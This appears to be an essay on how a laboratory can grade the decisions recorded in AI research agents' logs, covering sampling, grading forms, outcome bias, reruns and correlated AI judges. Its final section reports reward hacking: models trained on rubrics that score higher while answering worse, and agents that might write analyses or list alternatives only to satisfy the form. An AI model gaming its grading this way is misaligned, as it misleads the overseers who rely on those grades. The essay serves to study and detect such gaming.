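The laboratory has 40 such logs and needs a list of the decisions in them, which software can help produce. *Atlas* (2026) displays a research agent's log as a tree, with branches for the paths the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured how much a model's final answer changed when researchers resampled its reasoning from a given sentence. Sentences with plans or backtracking affected the answer more than those with recalled facts or calculations, so plans and reversals are sensible places to look for decisions.

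The list of an agent's decisions should include every point where a result came in that could have changed the plan, whether or not the agent changed it. Keeping a failing strategy is also a decision, and like a manager's decision to keep a stock, it is easy to overlook in the records. A list of only the changes would miss most of the agent's decisions. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 runs in which agents trained language models for particular tasks. The agents changed their training strategy in only 74 of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next (2.1%).

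Suppose the list has 1,200 entries. The laboratory selects 30 that someone flagged as suspicious and draws another 60 at random, because flagged cases alone would provide no baseline. Graders rate 18 of the flagged decisions and nine of the random ones as poor. The estimated rate of poor decisions across the whole list is 9 in 60, or 15%, with a margin of error of about nine points. Pooling the two groups would give 27 in 90, or 30%, but the increase would come entirely from how the laboratory picked the cases. Graders shouldn't know which decisions were flagged, since a note about an earlier verdict was enough to overturn many correct judgments in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

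### Cutting the log

For each decision, someone who won't be grading it cuts the log between the test results and the agent's response to them. They also have to restore the files to their state at that point. Otherwise, a results folder may contain experiments from day four, and a file called "instructions_final" reveals what the agent did next. If the agent was working from a summary of its earlier context, graders should get the summary instead of the history it replaced.

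It is hard to cut a log without revealing how it ended. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, cut logs from software engineering and machine-learning research to test whether other models could choose the better of two directions. They had a language model find the decisions, hide the later work and describe both options in neutral, parallel wording. They told it to avoid words such as "correctly" and "mistakenly", and options that nobody would seriously propose. This produced 1,809 questions. They then discarded 1,080 of them because four AI judges all picked the right option without seeing the log. If the judges had been guessing, all four would have been right on about 113 questions.

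Some of these questions probably contained an obviously bad option rather than a clue to the ending. In one example, the agent could either return memorized answers to three known problems or keep a program that tried to solve all of them. But the model that described the options had read the whole run, and a person preparing a log for review would have too, so it is safer for the graders to write down the options themselves. They can also note what they expect the agent to do next. If nearly all of them are right, the log may have been cut off too late.

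### The form

Graders list the options before they see which one the agent chose. They then read the agent's choice and stated reasons, and fill in the rest of the form. One grader's entries for the retraining decision might look like this.

| Field | Grader's entry | Why the form includes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Options open** | Test on 400 questions, about six hours; check the training examples for mistakes; drop retraining | Directs attention to what the agent could have done, before the grader knows what it did |
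| **Chance that the dropped idea works** | 20% | Records the odds before hindsight can change them |
| **Evidence, other explanations, use of budget** (1–5 each) | 1, 2, 3 | Keeps separate faults that a single score would hide |
| **Quality of the choice** (1–5) | 2 | Is the overall grade, which the grader judges separately |
| **Confidence** | Strong | Distinguishes clear cases from close ones |
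| **Reason, with its place in the log** | Never worked out what 110 questions could detect (hour 10) | Lets someone else check the grade |
| **Faults in the system** | None | Keeps a bad context summary from counting against the choice |

The three separate items use the definitions given earlier for research decisions, but the overall scale needs its own. A 1 means no competent researcher with this information would have made the choice. A 2 means a clearly better option was available and feasible with the agent's resources. A 3 means the choice was defensible but could easily have been improved. A 4 means the reviewer has only minor reservations, and a 5 means the choice was as good as anyone could expect.

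AI graders can use the same form, though the laboratory should keep all their item scores. In Yan and colleagues' study, the average of the main judge's five separate ratings distinguished successful runs slightly better than the overall score from the same reply (an AUC of 0.728 compared with 0.705). Four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added nothing measurable to what the visible result and the cost of the run already showed. The main judge, with 32 billion, did add something, but eight simple counts, such as how many searches and tests the agent ran, captured most of it. A program can collect these counts from every log before anyone pays for a judge.

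### Revealing the ending

After submitting the form, each grader reads the rest of the log and rates the choice again. Suppose five graders first rate the retraining decision 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for an average of 2.0. They then read that the agent met its target and rate the decision 3, 3, 3, 2 and 3, for an average of 2.8. If the later log contains nothing new about what the agent knew at hour ten, the rise of 0.8 is the effect of the outcome. The first rating stands as the grade, unless the graders find in the rest of the log a problem the agent had noticed, or could easily have checked for, before the decision.

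To measure outcome bias across many decisions, the laboratory has to separate the runs that ended well from those that ended badly. If ratings rise by 0.5 after good endings and fall by 0.6 after bad ones, the outcome makes a difference of 1.1 points. With equal numbers of each, averaging all the changes together would give only −0.05. Even 1.1 could be too low, because people tend to stick to a rating they have already submitted. To measure the effect without that first commitment, the laboratory could give some of the decisions to other graders who read the whole log before rating anything.

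Pan and colleagues had two people review 100 of their questions in two similar steps. The reviewers chose a direction, then read how both directions had turned out and judged which decision was better. They expressed a clear preference in 172 of these second judgments, and 170 of those matched the answer key. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.973). Pan and colleagues take this as support for the key, but the key was based on the same results the reviewers had just read, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone could have recognized the better option at the time. The reviewers' first choices would be a better test of that.

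### How many graders

Graders work alone until all the ratings are in, because physicians who discussed charts in pairs came to agree with their partners but not with anyone else. Afterwards, the graders can meet to agree on how to apply the form's definitions to future logs.

A pilot shows how many graders the laboratory needs. Suppose four people each grade the same 30 decisions, and the reliability of a single rating is 0.36. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four graders would have a reliability of 0.69, and the average of seven would have a reliability of 0.80. If each decision takes 40 minutes to grade, seven graders would need 420 hours in total for all 90 decisions, and two would need 120. Two graders are enough to estimate averages, so the laboratory could use two for most decisions and add the other five when the grade of a single decision matters, for example when someone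 wants to change the agent because of it.

The pilot should also include a few decisions with planted errors, to check that the form can tell good choices from bad ones.

### Running the decision again

Unlike a hospital, a laboratory can restart the case at hour ten as often as it can afford to, if it saved the agent's files and context. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) sets out the method for agents playing computer games. The researchers restore the state at the decision, make the agent take one of the options, let the same unchanged model continue, and record how much the score rises. The value of the option is the average over *K* continuations:

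value = (1/*K*) × sum of (final score − score at the decision)

For the retraining decision, a continuation can count as 1 if it meets the 20% target and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 10 continuations after dropping retraining, and in 6 of 10 when it has to run the larger test first. The difference is 0.30, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/10 + 0.6 × 0.4/10) = 0.21

Ten continuations of each option are therefore too few to rule out that the options are equally good. With 50 of each and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 0.10, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.11 to 0.49. The 50 continuations after dropping retraining would also show that the original run was rather lucky to meet its target.

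The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study each had $3,000 for model usage. If each of the 100 continuations used half that amount, rerunning one decision would cost $150,000, so a laboratory would have to save full reruns for important decisions or short runs.

Resampling only the agent's next choice takes far less compute. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single chain of reasoning is an inadequate guide to how a model decides, and that researchers should study many samples from the same point. If the agent drops retraining in 18 of 20 samples, it has a tendency that the laboratory may want to correct. If it does so in only 2, the choice in the original log was unusual, and changing the agent because of it would achieve little.

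*Davinci-Tool* (2026) reuses the recorded run as one of the branches, so comparing three options at each of five decisions takes 11 completed runs instead of 15. It allows randomness only at the decision itself, after which the model always takes its most likely next step. That removes some of the luck from the comparison, but each option gets only one continuation, which may not be typical. Reusing the recorded run is also risky in a review of flagged decisions. If someone flagged the run because it went badly, counting it makes the agent's choice look worse than it was.

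Luck after a decision can affect the outcome more than the decision itself. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) compared two ways of using simulated continuations in the game Craftax: picking the single best continuation and following it to the end, or picking the first action with the best average result. Choosing by first action achieved 10.6% of the gain from choosing the best continuation (95% interval 6.4% to 16.5%). Most of the gain from the best continuation came from picking a lucky version of events, often after the same first action. If a grader compared only one continuation of each option, the same kind of luck would affect the result.

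### Three research runs with a forced change of strategy

Lim and colleagues applied this idea to AI research. They examined three completed runs in which an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, had ten hours to raise a small model's test score. In each run, the agent kept training the model on worked examples even though progress had stalled. The researchers restarted each run partway through and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative, based mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from automatic checks of its own answers. In another restart from the same point, they only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy. All versions had the same hardware and remaining time.

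| Test | Agent's original continuation | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School mathematics** | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| **Programming** | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |

On a third test, of competition mathematics, the switch raised the score from 0 to 2 problems out of 30, too small a gain to mean much. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept training on worked examples every time.

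Each option had a single continuation, so these scores reflect luck as well as strategy. In programming, the original continuation and the "reconsider" version used the same kind of training but finished 20 points apart, nearly twice the 10.8-point gain from switching. The school mathematics result is more convincing, because the two versions that kept the old strategy scored almost the same.

These were also unusually poor runs. Three other runs with the same setup, but no human instruction to switch, averaged 77.3% in school mathematics and 62.8% in programming. The switch brought the programming run up to that average and left the mathematics run well below it. Lim and colleagues chose the restart points and the alternatives after the runs had finished, and they claim only that a better route was available. For a decision review, the results are evidence that the agent could have improved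 a poor run, but they don't show that an agent should switch whenever progress stalls.

### What reruns can't separate from the choice

A rerun measures how good a choice is for an agent that continues as this one would. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (Labarta, Pahde and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this dependence on the agent can matter. The agents repaired faults in a simulated computer network simple enough for the researchers to calculate exactly how many repairs remained after every action, so they could check reruns against an action's true effect.

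Researchers took 102 actions by the model Qwen3-14B, of which 83 had repaired something and 19 had broken something. They restarted the agent four times from the state before each action and four times from the state after it, reusing states where they could, and compared the success rates. This gave 75 of the actions a value of zero, including all 19 harmful ones. The value had the correct sign for 26 of the other 27.

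The harmful actions scored zero because the agent was mostly going to fail anyway. From 85 of the 102 starting states, none of its continuations succeeded, so breaking something else couldn't lower the success rate. Similarly, if a research agent can't interpret a large experiment, making it run one in reruns wouldn't improve its results, even if running the experiment was the right choice. A laboratory could have a stronger agent continue from the decision, but that would measure the choice's value to the stronger agent, not the original one.

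The 544 continuations took 26 minutes on two high-end processors. Labarta and colleagues estimate that valuing every action in their 30 sets of runs this way would take about 6,000 processor-hours. Calculating the exact values took no model time, but it relied on a count of the repairs remaining, and research tasks rarely have an equivalent.

Reruns also hold the truth of the matter fixed, which can bring hindsight back into the grade. Retraining either works on this model or it doesn't, and that stays the same in all 100 continuations. Suppose the agent meets its target 30% of the time if it drops retraining. If it runs the larger test first, it succeeds 60% of the time if retraining works, and 28% of the time if it doesn't, because the test uses up six hours. The agent didn't know which was the case, and put properly, the odds were 21 to 79. The larger test therefore offered a success rate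 of

0.21 × 0.60 + 0.79 × 0.28 ≈ 0.35

At hour ten, the larger test was the better choice by about five percentage points. Reruns would show an advantage of 30 points if retraining works and a disadvantage of two if it doesn't, because they average out the agent's luck but not its uncertainty about the world. Averaging over many similar decisions would average out both, as two million sales did for the portfolio managers. For a single decision, a grader can use reruns to estimate figures such as the 60% and the 28%, but has to estimate the 21% from the evidence available at the time.

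### No agreed standard of care

Research has no equivalent of medicine's trials and guidelines for deciding when an agent should give up an idea. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which describes training models to write research plans, acknowledges that comparing two plans can be quite subjective. The right choice also depends on how many agents and how much time are available. A laboratory running 100 agents might want ten of them to pursue ideas with a 5% chance of success, while a student with one agent and a deadline probably wouldn't want to use it on such an idea.

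Results can be a misleading standard for judging a decision, because the deciding evidence may appear only afterward. Pan and colleagues count the direction that turned out better as the right answer. For 69 of their 502 questions, the deciding evidence appeared only after the agent had done a further check or more substantial work. On these questions, the 14 models they tested chose the better direction only 21% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%, because a model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders.

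But the best models weren't guessing at random. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 89% of all questions, and a model that consistent would score nearly 50% if its choices were unrelated to which direction won. It scored 22% on the 69 questions, so it very likely chose the losing direction on most of them. The model may have poor judgment, or many of the losing directions may have been the sensible choice at the time. Pan and colleagues found many of their questions by looking for approaches that an agent tried first and then abandoned, which would pick out reasonable ideas that happened to fail.

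A laboratory can instead write its own standard before the review starts. For example, it might require an agent to run a decisive test before dropping an idea if the idea still has at least a 10% chance of being right and the test would use less than 10% of the remaining time. The retraining decision breaks this rule, since the chance was 21% and the test needed six of the remaining 110 hours. Other thresholds could also be reasonable, but graders would at least apply the same ones. The laboratory should give the agent the rule too, or a low grade may only show that the agent failed to guess the laboratory's preferences. After a few hundred decisions, the laboratory can adjust the thresholds based on how often the dropped ideas proved right.

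### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Hiring seven human graders per decision is expensive, so a laboratory will want to use seven language models instead. But the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that graders err independently, and language models' errors are correlated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

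*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2. However many such models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On two further sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority vote of all nine by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that picked the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent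 from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies, without the others, reached 93.3%. A mixed panel is therefore useful for finding errors that similar models share, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

Both studies used short questions with known answers. Errors on research logs could overlap more or less than they did in those studies, and a pilot that used only AI graders wouldn't show how much. Suppose 36% of the variation in the graders' ratings reflects real differences between decisions, 32% reflects mistakes that all the models share, and 32% is independent noise. The pilot would estimate each model's reliability at 0.68, because it couldn't distinguish shared mistakes from real differences. The formula would then predict a reliability of 0.94 for seven models. Their true reliability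 would be 0.36/(0.36 + 0.32 + 0.32/7) ≈ 0.50, and adding more models could not raise it above 0.53. The pilot therefore also needs human graders, and the laboratory should compare their ratings with the models' ratings.

### Agents trained on their grades

A laboratory with thousands of graded decisions will probably want to train agents on them, which may help. Pan and colleagues trained a small model on some of their questions, and its score on questions from unfamiliar tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When the trained model advised another agent on 41 programming tasks, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. However, the advice benefited from earlier runs on the same tasks, which had shown where the important decisions would come.

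Training a model to score well on a form is riskier. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained on a checklist for medical consultations. Their coverage of the required items rose by five points, but the appropriateness of their answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The decline showed only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training.

A stronger grader doesn't solve this problem if the form omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that trained models beat their original versions when leading AI judges used the form, but the same class of judges preferred the originals when comparing answers without it. The trained models came closest on science questions, where they won 37.6% of the comparisons. The form rewarded completeness, and the models had become wordier and less accurate.

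An agent trained on the form above could learn to write a power calculation before every decision and then ignore it, or to list five alternatives that it never seriously considers. Graders can make this harder by giving credit for what the agent did, such as running the larger test, rather than for what it wrote. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the criteria during training, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It also uses a stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. A judge that is always too generous couldn't produce that pattern, because its scores would only shift by a constant amount.

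Reruns can provide a similar check for research agents. Every few weeks, the laboratory could take a random sample of new decisions and use reruns to compare the option the agent chose with the best alternative its graders had listed. If grades on the form keep rising but the chosen options do no better in the reruns than before, the agents have probably learned to score well on the form rather than to make better decisions.
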